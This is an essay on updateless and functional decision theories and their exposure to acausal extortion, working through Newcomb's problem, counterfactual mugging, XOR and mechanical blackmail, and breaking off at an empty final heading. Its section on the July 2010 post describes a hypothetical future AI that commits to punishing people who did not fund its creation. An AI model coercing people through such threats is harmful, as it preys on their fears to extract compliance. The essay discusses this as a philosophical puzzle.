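# Updateless and functional decision theories and their exposure to acausal extortion

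## Decision theories, predictions and threats that are never sent

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, given what it wants and believes. The main theories agree on most everyday choices, but they disagree when somebody has predicted the agent's choice and already acted on the prediction, because it is unclear whether the agent should treat that earlier action as settled. Updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) are two proposals for choosing well in such cases.

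Acausal extortion relies on the same sort of prediction. The extorter sends no message. The target reasons about what some extorter would do, concludes that refusing an unspoken demand may lead to harm, and so complies. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether UDT and FDT make an agent more or less vulnerable to such threats than older theories do.

### Newcomb's problem

The usual test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in 1969. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only box B. She has since left, and the agent can now take both boxes or only box B.

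Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news about how things are. If the agent learned that it had taken only box B, it would expect $990,000, because the million would be there with probability 0.99. If it learned that it had taken both boxes, it would expect only $11,000, from a 1% chance of $1,001,000 and a 99% chance of $1,000. The EDT agent therefore takes only box B.

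Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best causal effects, holding fixed everything the act cannot cause. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in box B. If p is the probability that box B is full, taking only that box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more for any value of p. The CDT agent therefore takes both. The predictor can follow this argument, so she leaves box B empty and the agent usually gets $1,000. Defenders of CDT know this and still favor taking both boxes. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, for example, grants in *On Functional Decision Theory* that almost all one-boxers get a million dollars while most two-boxers get a thousand, but he holds that two-boxing is the rational choice because it guarantees $1,000 more than one-boxing.

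An agent that follows FDT chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision function everywhere that function is computed, including inside predictors. A decision function here means the whole procedure that turns an agent's beliefs and goals into an action. If the procedure outputs "one box", the agent takes one box, and the predictor, who has an accurate model of the procedure, very probably filled box B. If it outputs "two boxes", the predictor very probably left box B empty. The expected values are again $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, so the agent takes one box. The agent assumes that if its action were different, a good model of that action would differ too, but it does not believe that its choice sends a signal back in time.

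The figures match EDT's, but FDT's reasoning differs, as an old puzzle about smoking shows. Suppose that a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, and that smoking itself is harmless. An agent following EDT in its plain form abstains, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. Agents following CDT or FDT smoke. The lesion contains no model of anyone's reasoning, so the FDT agent has no reason to think that the lesion's presence depends on its decision. Yudkowsky and Soares think the puzzle is badly confused, because among EDT agents nobody would smoke and the correlation would vanish, but it does show how they want to distinguish a predictor from a mere correlation.

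### Subjunctive dependence

Functional decision theory uses the term "subjunctive dependence" for the link between a predictor and the agent it predicts when both compute the same function, so that their outputs agree without either causing the other. For example, suppose two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both compute 6288 + 1048. Anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other shows the same, though no signal has passed between them. It makes no sense to imagine one of them correctly getting a different sum while the other still gets 7336. If both calculators are also pink, that is a coincidence, since the owner of one could have bought a green calculator without changing the color of the other.

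This applies even if the predictor is not a copy of the agent. It could work from notes on scratch paper, as long as they capture how the agent decides. Errors weaken the link between the prediction and the decision but don't destroy it, just as two calculators doing the same sum are still linked even though a cosmic ray might corrupt one's display.

The idea is older than FDT. Yudkowsky sketched it as timeless decision theory (TDT), from which FDT descends, in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a 2009 post on the community blog LessWrong. In his example, a calculator on Mars and another on Venus both compute 123 × 456. Someone could know the complete physical starting state of each calculator without knowing the answer, yet on seeing 56,088 on Mars would immediately expect 56,088 on Venus. Yudkowsky argued that ordinary causal diagrams cannot represent this, because once the starting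 states are known, no correlation should remain. He therefore added a node for the result of the abstract computation. A TDT agent chooses as though it controlled the node for its own decision computation, and with it every instance and simulation of that computation.

Nobody yet knows how to draw such diagrams in general. Researchers have methods for discovering causal structure from observation and experiment, but none for discovering which things depend subjunctively on which. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. The gap matters little in Newcomb's problem, which stipulates a good predictor. It matters much more with extortion, because the target would have to establish whether the extorter's decision to threaten depends on the target's decision function.

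### Policies, priors and updating

Decision theories also differ in how they use evidence. An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before the evidence arrives. An agent following CDT or EDT updates when it observes something. It revises its probabilities, drops the possibilities that the observation rules out, and picks the best act given the revised probabilities. An agent can instead choose a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to every observation it might make. It chooses the policy that looks best from its prior and follows it whatever it later observes.

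A version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes shows the difference. The predictor now fills box B if and only if she predicts that the agent would leave box A behind on seeing both boxes full. An agent that sees two full boxes and updates on this is choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. An agent following either CDT or EDT takes both boxes, and because the predictor anticipates this, it will rarely see two full boxes. Judged from the prior, always taking both boxes is worth $11,000, while leaving box A when box B is full and taking the $1,000 when box B is empty is worth $990,010.

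Under UDT, an agent chooses the policy that looks best from its prior and follows it whatever it later observes. The cryptographer Wei Dai introduced the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which asks readers to imagine themselves as an algorithm with access to its own source code. The algorithm treats the world as a program, or a range of possible programs, in which its own code appears in various places. Given some input, it works out how those programs would run for each output it might return, and returns the output with the highest expected utility. It never responds to the input by setting a program's probability to zero and rescaling the rest.

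Dai's first example is a puzzle LessWrong users knew as counterfactual mugging. An agent has $100, and a fair coin is tossed. If it lands heads, a predictor asks for the $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that sees heads and updates on it gains nothing by paying. Before the toss, however, paying is the better policy if the predictor never errs. The agent ends up with either nothing or $10,100, an average of $5,050, whereas refusing leaves it with $100 either way. The UDT agent therefore pays even after seeing heads.

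UDT agents still use evidence, because their policies can depend on any observation. In another of Dai's examples, an agent must forecast the colour of balls drawn from an urn that starts with five red and five white. The best policy is to announce the share of red balls still in the urn, as an updating agent would. But a UDT agent never stops caring about the branches that an observation has ruled out. This matters for extortion because those branches may include one in which nobody ever made a threat.

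UDT and FDT thus stress different things. UDT is known for refusing to condition on observations, and FDT for counting every copy of the decision function. The contrast is mostly one of emphasis, though. Dai's algorithm already counted every program that calls its code, along with every program logically equivalent to it. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, accordingly describe UDT as resting on two insights, the choice of policies and the attention to logical as well as causal connections. FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares published it has both features too. Their formula departs from CDT by intervening on the output of the decision function in place of the physical act. It also handles an observation by switching to the output for that observation, without conditioning the model of the world on it. (The formula picks one action at a time; in a footnote they say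 that they prefer a version that ranges over whole policies.)

In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) treat FDT as CDT with two separate changes. FDT is updateless, and it uses a logical notion of cause, under which changing one's own policy also changes the policy of anyone running the same code. Combining the options gives six theories, which they try on Newcomb's problem, its transparent version, and a prisoner's dilemma against a twin. In that dilemma, both players run identical source code, and each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

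| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| FDT with updating | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

Only the updateless theories leave the $1,000 behind in the transparent case. The row for updateless CDT shows that updatelessness is not enough for cooperation with the twin, because the agent must also connect its choice to its twin's, either evidentially or logically. MacDermott and colleagues leave UDT out of the table. They point out that neither UDT nor FDT has a full formal definition, but the kinds of dependence that the two theories are meant to capture seem to be the same. Arguments about extortion therefore tend to apply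 to both theories or to neither, at least where the choice of a whole policy is what matters.

### The parts of a threat

The essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* starts with a case in which Alice and Bob own $10,000 each. Alice can press a button that wipes out everything Bob owns, but pressing it costs her $500. She demands $1,000 from Bob in return for not pressing it. Every extortion involves a demand, a loss c to the target from complying, a harm d to the target if the extorter carries out the threat, and a loss to the extorter from carrying it out. Bob's case, the running example here, has c = 1 and d = 10 in thousands of dollars.

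Paying can cost Bob more than the sum demanded. If other people learn from one payment that Bob pays, c should also include the cost of the threats that follow. Once Bob has refused, pressing the button gains Alice nothing and costs her $500, so Bob may doubt that she would do it. The threat is weak unless she has bound herself in advance or expects a reputation for ruthlessness to repay the expense. If Bob takes the threat as given and considers only this encounter, he should pay when he thinks the probability that she would press the button after a refusal is higher than c/d, which is one in ten.

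On payoffs alone, the scene looks like haggling over a sale, since both sides are better off if the target pays than if the button is pressed. The essay distinguishes the two by comparing each with a default. Trade makes both parties better off than they would have been by default, whereas an extorter threatens to make the target worse off than that. What counts as the default is admittedly vague, and anyone who wants to accept trades but refuse extortion has to tolerate that.

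### Received threats and unsent ones

Bob hears Alice's demand, so he faces a received threat, one that reaches the target as a message or event. Soares and Fallenstein describe a more elaborate example, in which a researcher has obtained the source code of an AI system that trades on the stock market and can predict its behaviour perfectly. The researcher has a virus that would cost both of them at least $150 million, and that stays inactive only if the AI wires the researcher $100 million within a day. The researcher is very cautious and releases the virus only when quite sure that the AI will pay. A CDT agent that finds the virus already released pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing at least $150 million. The researcher released the virus because they predicted this response.

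In acausal extortion, the target learns of the threat only by reasoning about what an extorter would do, with no message or causal contact. The LessWrong wiki's article *Roko’s basilisk* gives a case with two agents separated in time. The later agent's code produces things the earlier agent likes if the earlier agent left it a large sum of money, and things the earlier agent dislikes if not. The earlier agent knows this code exactly and is certain that the later agent will exist. This knowledge alone seems to put the earlier agent under pressure to pay, although nobody has asked it to. Only the threat is acausal, since any money the earlier agent leaves would reach the later agent in the ordinary way.

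For this to work, the target needs reason to believe that the extorter exists or will exist, and a model of it good enough to reveal both the demand and the punishment. The extorter also needs a reason to follow through. A later extorter that used CDT would see the target's choice as already made and would not use resources to punish it, and the target could learn this from the extorter's code. An extorter that used TDT or UDT might reason differently, because the target's accurate model of it is in effect a copy of its own decision procedure. Decision theory therefore affects both the target's choice to comply and the extorter's choice to punish.

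The target's best policy depends largely on how the extorter uses its predictions. A responsive extorter, such as the cautious researcher with the virus, threatens only if it predicts that the target would pay. A resolute extorter threatens whatever it predicts, and carries out the threat if the target refuses. Suppose that c = 1, d = 10 and the predictions are accurate. A target whose policy is to pay loses 1 against either kind of extorter. A target whose policy is to refuse loses nothing against a responsive extorter, because the threat never comes, but loses 10 against a resolute one. An agent that weighs policies from its prior might therefore pay, to avoid the harm from resolute extorters, or refuse, to avoid attracting threats from responsive ones.

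It is unclear whether good enough prediction on both sides would rule out one kind of extorter. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers the extreme case, in which two agents can read and simulate each other's code, and finds no obvious answer. The extorter may foresee a refusal and give up. At first sight, it is just as plausible that the extorter verifiably commits to following through, and that the target foresees this and gives in.

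### The post of July 2010

The worry about acausal extortion goes back to a July 2010 LessWrong post by a user named Roko. Yudkowsky, who founded the site, had proposed that a future AI should pursue what humanity would want on fuller reflection, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. Roko argued that such an AI, wanting to have existed sooner, might have committed itself to punishing people who knew about the risks of human extinction and did not give all their disposable income to reducing them. He concluded that nobody should build an AI of that design. Later retellings often turned this into an appeal for donations, a mistake that *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk* tries to correct. Most commenters rejected the argument, objecting that an AI which already existed would only waste resources by punishing past choices. Yudkowsky replied angrily that people should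 not think about distant blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive, and that the obvious equilibrium was to accept beneficial acausal trades and ignore acausal blackmail. He then deleted the post and banned the subject for several years. Outsiders took the ban as a sign that LessWrong's users believed the argument. Yudkowsky later wrote that he had never thought Roko's scenario correct but had feared that some unknown variant might be. He also objected that an extorting AI would much prefer its targets to believe in the punishment without using any resources to carry it out, and that no human knows enough about such an AI to rule out the bluff. The ban has since ended, but in May 2023 LessWrong's moderators were still meeting a newly frightened user about once a month, according to *Worrying less about acausal extortion*. The wiki's *Roko’s basilisk* says that nobody has formally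 shown that TDT, UDT or any similar theory leads an agent to give in to blackmail, or formally defined an equilibrium free of blackmail.

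## The case that these theories are exposed

Even without a formal proof, there is a serious argument that UDT and FDT agents might give in to acausal extortion because of the features that distinguish them from CDT agents. A CDT agent considers only what its act would cause, and its act cannot affect an extorter with whom it has no contact. UDT and FDT agents give weight to branches that their evidence has ruled out, treat their choice as determining what a predictor's model of them shows, and keep to the policy that looked best at the start. Each of these features could allow a threat to influence them even if nobody sent it.

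### Paying for a branch that did not happen

Counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor asks for $100 after a coin toss, is the standard example of an agent paying for the sake of a branch it knows is not actual. In *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Vladimir Nesov removed every ordinary reason for paying. The predictor, Omega, is honest, and the coin has already landed on the side where Omega asks for money. The agent learns of the deal only now, so it could not have signed a contract binding it to pay. Omega will not come back, so the agent cannot gain from a reputation for paying. Nesov also stipulates that the coin lands the same way in almost every branch of the quantum multiverse, so the agent cannot reason that another version of it is collecting the reward. The only remaining reason to pay is the calculation from before the toss, by which a policy of paying comes out $4,950 ahead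 on average.

A CDT agent keeps the $100 because the coin has already been tossed, so paying would cause only the loss of the money.

A UDT agent pays because its choice also matters in the universe where the coin fell the other way. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (cousin_it, 2010) says that the agent does not "even notice" that it is in the universe where it loses.

Paying looks less perverse when we consider the winning toss. One commenter under Nesov's post imagined Omega appearing after a win and apologizing that it would have handed over $10,000, but had predicted that the person would refuse to pay after a loss. Anyone who heard this would wish they had been the sort of person who pays.

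The same problem can be posed with a harm d = 10 in place of the reward, and a price c = 1. A fair coin decides whether an extorter comes into existence. If it does, it harms the target whenever it predicts that the target would have refused to pay in the branch without an extorter. The coin lands, and the target learns that no extorter will ever exist. The target can still pay by doing whatever the extorter would have wanted. Judged from before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected loss of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and a policy of refusing has an expected loss of 0.5 × 10 = 5. The UDT agent therefore pays to appease an extorter that does not exist, while the CDT agent pays nothing because it no longer takes the extorter into account.

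The set-up is strange because the extorter has to care about what happens in a world it is not part of, though it could if it wants some cause advanced everywhere. The case is also extreme, but the same reasoning applies when the evidence has only made an extorter very unlikely, because the UDT agent still gives the extorter its original weight.

One of Nesov's readers soon proposed a more extreme case, in which Omega asks the agent to murder fifteen people and would have explained how to build a safe artificial intelligence if the coin had landed the other way. Some readers accepted the deal. Another objected that anyone who seems to face such a request is more likely to have gone insane than to have met Omega. That objection is sensible, but it concerns the probabilities and not UDT's rule for using them, so a UDT agent with the wrong prior would still commit the murders.

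Another comment introduced "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. Suppose an agent will meet either Omega or No-mega and must choose its policy beforehand. With Nesov's dollar amounts, paying Omega is the better policy only if the chance of meeting No-mega is below about one third. Other readers replied that the agent in the puzzle has actually met Omega, while No-mega is pure speculation, and that for every No-mega one could invent an opposite being who cancels it out.

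This defense works for the mugging, but it is much weaker for acausal extortion. Omega appears and explains the deal, which distinguishes it from the other predictors an agent might imagine. An acausal extorter never appears, so for each one that punishes refusal, the target can imagine another that punishes compliance, and only the target's prior favors either. The target can still be exposed to extortion, but how exposed it is depends on a prior that the theory does not supply.

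### Settling what a predictor's model shows

An extorter gains from threatening only if the threat can change what the target does. Suppose a distant extorter has a good model of the target and is considering a practice of harming everyone it expects to refuse. If the target uses CDT, the extorter will predict refusal whether or not it adopts the practice, since nothing the target does could affect the extorter. The practice would use some of the extorter's resources without any gain.

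An FDT target is different because its decision depends on what it expects the extorter to do to refusers. To evaluate complying, it supposes that its decision function outputs "comply". The extorter's model of that function then also outputs "comply", so the extorter has no reason to do harm. To evaluate refusing, the target supposes that the function outputs "refuse". The model then outputs "refuse" too, and the extorter does harm with some probability. By adopting a practice of harming refusers, the extorter raises that probability and may make the target prefer to comply. The extorter can therefore gain from threatening an FDT agent in a way it never could from threatening a CDT agent.

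*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) calls situations like this "predictive dilemmas" and compares modeling an agent to judging it by its reputation. The comparison fits extortion well, since people with a reputation for paying attract demands. A reputation normally depends on observed behavior, but a sufficiently good model would give an agent a reputation even among those who have never observed it.

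*Is acausal extortion possible?*, a question posted on LessWrong, takes the worry further. It argues that if the universe holds enormous numbers of copies of the target, some of them will surely give in, so the extorter can expect at least a slight profit. This leaves out the cost of carrying out threats. Alice demands $1,000 from Bob and spends $500 if she presses the button. If she makes the same threat against many people and always follows through, she gains $1,000 from each one who pays and loses $500 on each one who refuses, so she comes out ahead only if more than a third of them pay. An extorter that sends no messages but really does punish also needs compliance to be common, and it would be common among FDT agents only if their reasoning does lead them to comply.

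### When complying beats refusing

The running example shows when that happens, if the target now knows of the extorter only by reasoning about it.

Take the CDT agent first, and let h be its probability that the harm will come. The extorter may have arranged the harm long ago on the basis of a prediction, or it may be about to inflict it on people the target cares about somewhere out of reach. Either way, the target's act does not influence the extorter's decision, so h is the same for both acts:

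- complying loses c + h × d = 1 + 10h
- refusing loses h × d = 10h

Refusing is better by exactly 1 for every value of h. An agent that thinks the harm is 30% likely expects to lose 4 if it complies and 3 if it refuses. Even an agent that is certain of the harm should refuse, since complying would only add to its losses. CDT agents therefore ignore threats that are never sent, however likely or terrible the harm.

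This depends on the extorter acting on a model of the target, because a CDT agent ignores harms that depend on a prediction its act can't affect. In the LessWrong wiki's case of two agents separated in time, the later agent might instead check whether the money had arrived. Not leaving the money would then cause the punishment, and a CDT agent that expected this would weigh the price against the harm.

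UDT and FDT agents compare policies. Let q be the probability that the harm follows from a policy of refusing, and suppose for now that complying prevents the harm altogether:

- complying loses c = 1
- refusing loses q × d = 10q

Complying is better when q is greater than c/d, which is one in ten here, as it was for Bob. An agent that puts q at 0.3 expects to lose 1 by complying and 3 by refusing, so it complies. If it puts q at 0.05, it expects to lose only 0.5 by refusing, so it refuses.

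Yudkowsky and Soares use this threshold themselves, so defenders of FDT cannot dismiss it as a misreading. Their blackmailer acts like the cautious researcher with the virus. Her program costs her and the agent $1,000,000 each unless the agent wires her $1,000, and she runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. An FDT agent refuses if her predictions are perfect. It still refuses if she wrongly predicts payment 0.09% of the time, because refusing then loses $900 on average and paying loses $1,000. Once her error rate exceeds 0.1%, which is c/d for these sums, the agent pays. The threat arrives as a letter here, but the agent's comparison of the two policies would come out the same if it had worked out the threat for itself.

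The extorter can also lower the threshold, c/d, by demanding less or threatening more. With a demand of 1 and a threatened harm of 10,000, a target should comply as soon as q exceeds one in ten thousand. Real blackmailers can threaten only what they have the means to do, and their victims can often check, but an extorter that exists only in the target's reasoning is free of both limits. A target that keeps imagining worse harms will eventually reach one that seems to justify complying, unless its estimate of q falls at least as fast as the harm grows.

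Complying may not prevent the harm, because some extorters might harm the target whatever its policy, and others, like No-mega, might punish those who comply. Let r be the probability that the harm follows from a policy of complying. The agent should then comply when q − r exceeds c/d. If q is 0.15 and r is 0.08, the difference is 0.07 and the agent should refuse, although q alone is above the threshold. As cousin_it points out, universes that the decision cannot affect add the same constant to every option, so extorters who would do harm in any case don't affect the choice. The agent has to estimate how much refusing raises the probability of harm, which is harder than estimating the chance that some hostile being exists.

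### Keeping to a plan after the reasons for it have gone

The remaining channel is the delay between choosing a policy and acting on it. Suppose an agent that knows very little settles on a policy of complying, and later learns that it has nothing to fear. A CDT agent would then choose again, whereas a UDT agent would do whatever its original policy prescribes for an agent that has learned this.

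That need not mean paying. "Comply unless the danger turns out to be unreal" is a perfectly good policy. Whether it is the best one depends on what the extorter wants. Suppose the prior probability of an extorter is 0.2, and that the agent will receive a reliable all-clear if and only if there is no extorter. A lenient extorter spares anyone who pays in the branch where it exists. A strict extorter spares only those who would have paid even after an all-clear. With c = 1 and d = 10, the average results are:

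| Policy | Lenient extorter | Strict extorter |
|---|---|---|
| Always comply | −1 | −1 |
| Comply unless the all-clear comes | −0.2 | −2.2 |
| Never comply | −2 | −2 |

Against a lenient extorter, the agent should comply only until it receives the all-clear. Against a strict one, the best policy as judged from the prior is to always comply, so four times out of five the agent will receive the all-clear and comply anyway. A CDT agent in the same position never complies, because it takes the harm as given before the all-clear and no longer expects any harm after it.

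An extorter would have some reason to be strict, because targets who can excuse themselves on receiving good news have a motive to look for it and to accept weak evidence. But a strict extorter has to predict what its target would do in circumstances that never arise in the extorter's own branch, which is difficult.

The strict case has the same structure as the mugging, since the agent pays on behalf of a branch that the evidence has excluded. But in the strict case, that branch may get its weight from an early mistake. The agent in the mugging knew that the coin was fair, whereas an agent that gave an extorter a 20% chance may have been naive, and it remains bound even after it learns better. The danger is worse for agents that rush to commit themselves before others do.

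CDT agents are not entirely safe either. Soares and Fallenstein show that a CDT agent able to rewrite itself would adopt a rule to do, from then on, whatever would have been best by causal reasoning at the moment of the rewrite. This helps it with any predictor who examines it later, because the rewrite is then one of the causes of the prediction. But it also exposes the agent to later extorters. If the agent expects somebody to model it next year and punish refusers, becoming a complier today would prevent the harm, and it should do so when the probability of such an extorter is above c/d. It is immune only to extorters whose predictions the rewrite cannot influence.

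### How far evidential decision theory shares the exposure

An EDT agent is not especially vulnerable to threats in branches that its evidence has excluded, because it updates on that evidence. It therefore refuses to pay the counterfactual mugger, as a CDT agent does. The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* says that EDT and CDT agents refuse and UDT agents pay, and describes TDT's answer as apparently undefined. Because an EDT agent updates, it also drops a plan to comply once new evidence shows that the danger is gone, unless it has bound itself to the plan.

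EDT is also exposed to extortion through prediction. If the extorter has a good model of the agent, complying is evidence that the extorter predicted compliance, and therefore that the harm will not occur. An EDT agent complies when the probability of harm given refusal exceeds the probability given compliance by more than c/d. In the running example, it behaves like an FDT agent as long as the correlation between its choice and the harm comes entirely from the extorter's model.

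When the correlation has another source, EDT agents are worse off. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a problem called XOR blackmail. A homeowner has heard a rumor of termites that would cost $1,000,000. A predictor known for honesty finds out whether the rumor is true, and sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if exactly one of two things holds: there are no termites and the homeowner will pay, or there are termites and the homeowner will not pay. A homeowner who follows EDT pays, because given the letter, paying means that the house has no termites. CDT and FDT homeowners refuse, since neither theory treats the state of the house as depending on their decision. So a predictor that cannot cause an infestation, or hurt an EDT agent in any other way, can still extract money from it by arranging for payment to be good news.

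### What has to be true for the argument to work

The case for exposure rests on three assumptions that are easy to grant in a thought experiment. They are that the target can model the extorter well enough to estimate q, that the extorter can model the target, and that refusing leaves q above the threshold. Wei Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists problems that Dai worked on before mostly leaving the subject, several of which bear directly on these assumptions. Dai knows of no definitive solution to any of them and is no longer sure that UDT is on the right track.

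The target has difficulty modelling the extorter. A UDT agent can read its own source code, so it can at least pose the question of how its output relates to another program's as a math problem. People have no such access to themselves, and Dai asks how they are supposed to reason about these correlations at all. Without an answer, a person who worries about acausal extortion has no principled way to estimate q, which the calculation in the running example requires. Any value they choose is a guess, though this does not show that q is small.

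An agent with full access to its code would still face another of Dai's problems, which is how to define what would follow if its algorithm gave an output that it does not give. If the algorithm complies, its refusal is logically impossible, like a wrong sum from a working calculator. Yet q is the probability of harm if it refuses. Dai asks whether to treat such suppositions as conditionals (what else is probably true if the agent refuses) or as counterfactuals (what would change if it did), and whether either definition leads to reasonable decisions.

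Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent that must take either $1 or $100. If a cosmic ray strikes the agent, it does the opposite of what it intended and has to pay $1,000 for a medical check. If the agent is almost certain that it takes the $1, then taking the $100 is strong evidence of a cosmic ray, so an EDT agent takes the $1. An agent that is almost certain that it complies with extorters could make a similar mistake, treating refusal as a sign that something had gone badly wrong and so overestimating the harm of refusing.

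The argument also tacitly assumes that the target cares about what happens in branches other than its own. Philosophers call values indexical when they depend on who or where one is, as when a person minds their own pain more than the same pain in an exact copy. Dai notes that UDT leaves such values out, because its utility function ranges over whole worlds and has no place for "me, here". Humans do seem to have them. Someone who cares only about their own branch has no reason to accept a loss there to protect a self in another, so the channel through excluded branches has little influence on them.

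The extorter's model of its target need not be very accurate. Suppose the target is sure that the extorter exists and that it harms everyone it expects to refuse, but its predictions are right only with probability a. A policy of refusing then loses 10a on average. A policy of complying loses 1, plus an average of 10(1 − a) because the extorter sometimes mistakes a complier for a refuser. Complying is better once a is above 0.55. Soares and Fallenstein mention programmers who can predict their own AI's choices with 90% accuracy. Against an extorter that accurate, refusing loses 9 on average and complying loses 2. An extorter that has only a few records of someone long dead may do no better than chance. At a = 0.5, the harm is equally likely under both policies, so complying only adds the loss of 1.

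Another puzzle on Dai's list suggests that having one's choices tied to those of others can be a disadvantage. In a large population of TDT or UDT agents with a few CDT agents among them, random pairs play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, without either player knowing which theory the other uses. The TDT and UDT agents cooperate because they are probably facing agents like themselves. The CDT agents defect against them and do better. In a later reply under cousin_it's post, Dai considers a lone CDT agent in such a population and concludes that it should take great care not to become a TDT agent, or even to become correlated with one by accident. The puzzle contains no threats, so it supports the exposure argument only by analogy, but it undermines the assumption that every agent would be better off using one of the newer theories.

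The hardest condition to establish is that refusing leaves q high enough, because q depends on how the extorter responds to the target's policy, and that policy depends on q. Dai says game theory is generally more confusing for UDT agents than anything CDT agents have to deal with. In one example from cousin_it's list of problems, two players each write down a sum of money. Each gets the sum they wrote if the total is no more than $10, and otherwise both get nothing. Two superintelligences would presumably take $5 each, but a human facing a superintelligence can write $9, knowing that it will foresee this and settle for $1. Dai thinks the problem is real. UDT as it stands ignores updates from observation but not from calculation, so it works out what the weaker player will do and then chooses the best response. A resolute extorter could exploit this too.

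A responsive extorter could not make a UDT or FDT agent pay. If refusing brings q down to zero, the agent refuses, based on the same calculation that would otherwise have made it pay.

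## The case that the same features make refusal credible

An extorter that threatens only when it expects payment will leave alone anyone it expects to refuse. The hard part is being someone who would refuse. The defense analyst Daniel Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, observed that threats tend to be implausible because carrying them out hurts the threatener, who therefore has to find some way to make the victim believe them. A victim's promise to refuse has the same weakness. Once a threat is in place, the victim in the running example loses 10 by refusing and only 1 by paying, so the extorter has good reason to doubt the promise.

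The main defenders of FDT, who wrote their papers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think the same features that seem to expose an FDT or UDT agent to extortion make its refusals believable.

### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares make the point with a case they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has a program that will publish information incriminating both her and the agent, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, she cannot stop it, and it sends the agent a letter saying that only the payment will. Because she does not want to incriminate herself, she runs the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay, and in the basic version her predictions are perfect.

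When the letter arrives, a CDT agent takes it as settled that the program is running and compares losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000. An EDT agent updates on the letter and makes the same comparison, so both pay. The blackmailer can follow this reasoning, so she knows she can safely run the program against either of them. Before she made her prediction, both agents would have paid up to $1,000 for a device that forced them to refuse, because with the device no letter would have come.

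An FDT agent holding the letter refuses to pay because it compares what would follow from each output of its decision function in this situation. If the output is "pay", the blackmailer's model of the agent also pays, so she runs the program and the agent loses $1,000. If the output is "refuse", her model also refuses, so she never runs the program and the agent loses nothing.

This looks like a mistake, because the agent is holding a letter while it reasons about a world without one. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the agent does use the letter, to identify which situation it is choosing for. But it still allows that its observations might have been different if its choice were different.

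Soares gives a fuller answer in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an exchange with an anonymous correspondent. To decide how to treat an agent, a predictor has to imagine it in situations that may never arise. A blackmailer who predicts perfectly imagines a refuser receiving her letter, sees that she would gain nothing, and does not send it. The refuser receives the letter only in her imagination, but its response there determines what she does in reality. In Soares's words, "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked, which is sufficient." Soares adds that every deterministic agent has to reason about impossible situations, because when it compares its options, all but the one it will take are impossible.

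The answer is persuasive about letters the blackmailer only imagines sending, but it is harder to apply to letters actually sent. If the predictor is perfect, no refuser ever receives a letter. A refuser who receives one has therefore learned that either the predictor makes mistakes or the refuser has misunderstood its own situation. The case for refusing then depends on how often predictors err.

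### Choosing the policy first

The case of the cautious researcher with the virus poses the same problem with larger sums. Soares and Fallenstein call it counterfactual blackmail and ask what kind of agent a programmer should build. The researcher would deploy the virus against an agent that pays, which would lose $100 million. The researcher would not deploy it against an agent that refuses, because releasing a virus that nobody pays to deactivate costs the researcher at least $150 million. The programmer should therefore build an agent that refuses.

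A CDT agent also favors refusing until it sees the virus. If it had to build another agent for this situation, it would build one that refuses. If it knew that somebody was about to steal its source code, it would pay to bind itself to refusing.

An agent that chooses policies applies the programmer's answer at the moment of action. It compares the available policies from its prior. A policy of paying if the virus appears leads the researcher to deploy it, which costs $100 million, while a policy of refusing leads the researcher to hold back, which costs nothing. The agent therefore chooses the policy of refusing, and follows it even if it then sees the virus.

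To make this seem less strange, Soares and Fallenstein suggest that the agent acts as if it could not tell whether it was really seeing the virus or was only part of the researcher's forecast. If it is in the forecast, refusing keeps the virus away. They also point out that an agent choosing among policies gives nothing up, because it can always adopt the policy of doing what an updating agent would do. An updating agent cannot always imitate one that chooses policies.

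In counterfactual blackmail, a UDT agent benefits from giving weight to branches that its evidence has excluded. The same weighting made it pay $100 in counterfactual mugging because of what it would have gained had the coin landed the other way. In the blackmail case, the excluded branch is the one in which the researcher never deployed the virus. An updating agent gives this branch no weight once the virus appears, so it considers only the harm from refusing. A UDT agent still counts the branch, which contains the entire benefit of refusing.

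A commenter on the LessWrong post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* generalizes the point, in reply to the suggestion that updateless agents are afraid of learning things. The commenter argues that updatelessness stops information from harming an agent, because after learning something the agent still coordinates with the versions of itself that learned something else. The blackmail letter, for example, harms CDT and EDT agents because they pay when they receive it, and the blackmailer sends it because they will. The commenter allows an exception for somebody who punishes others simply for having learned something, but expects that person to lose by it.

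### What the extorter can foresee

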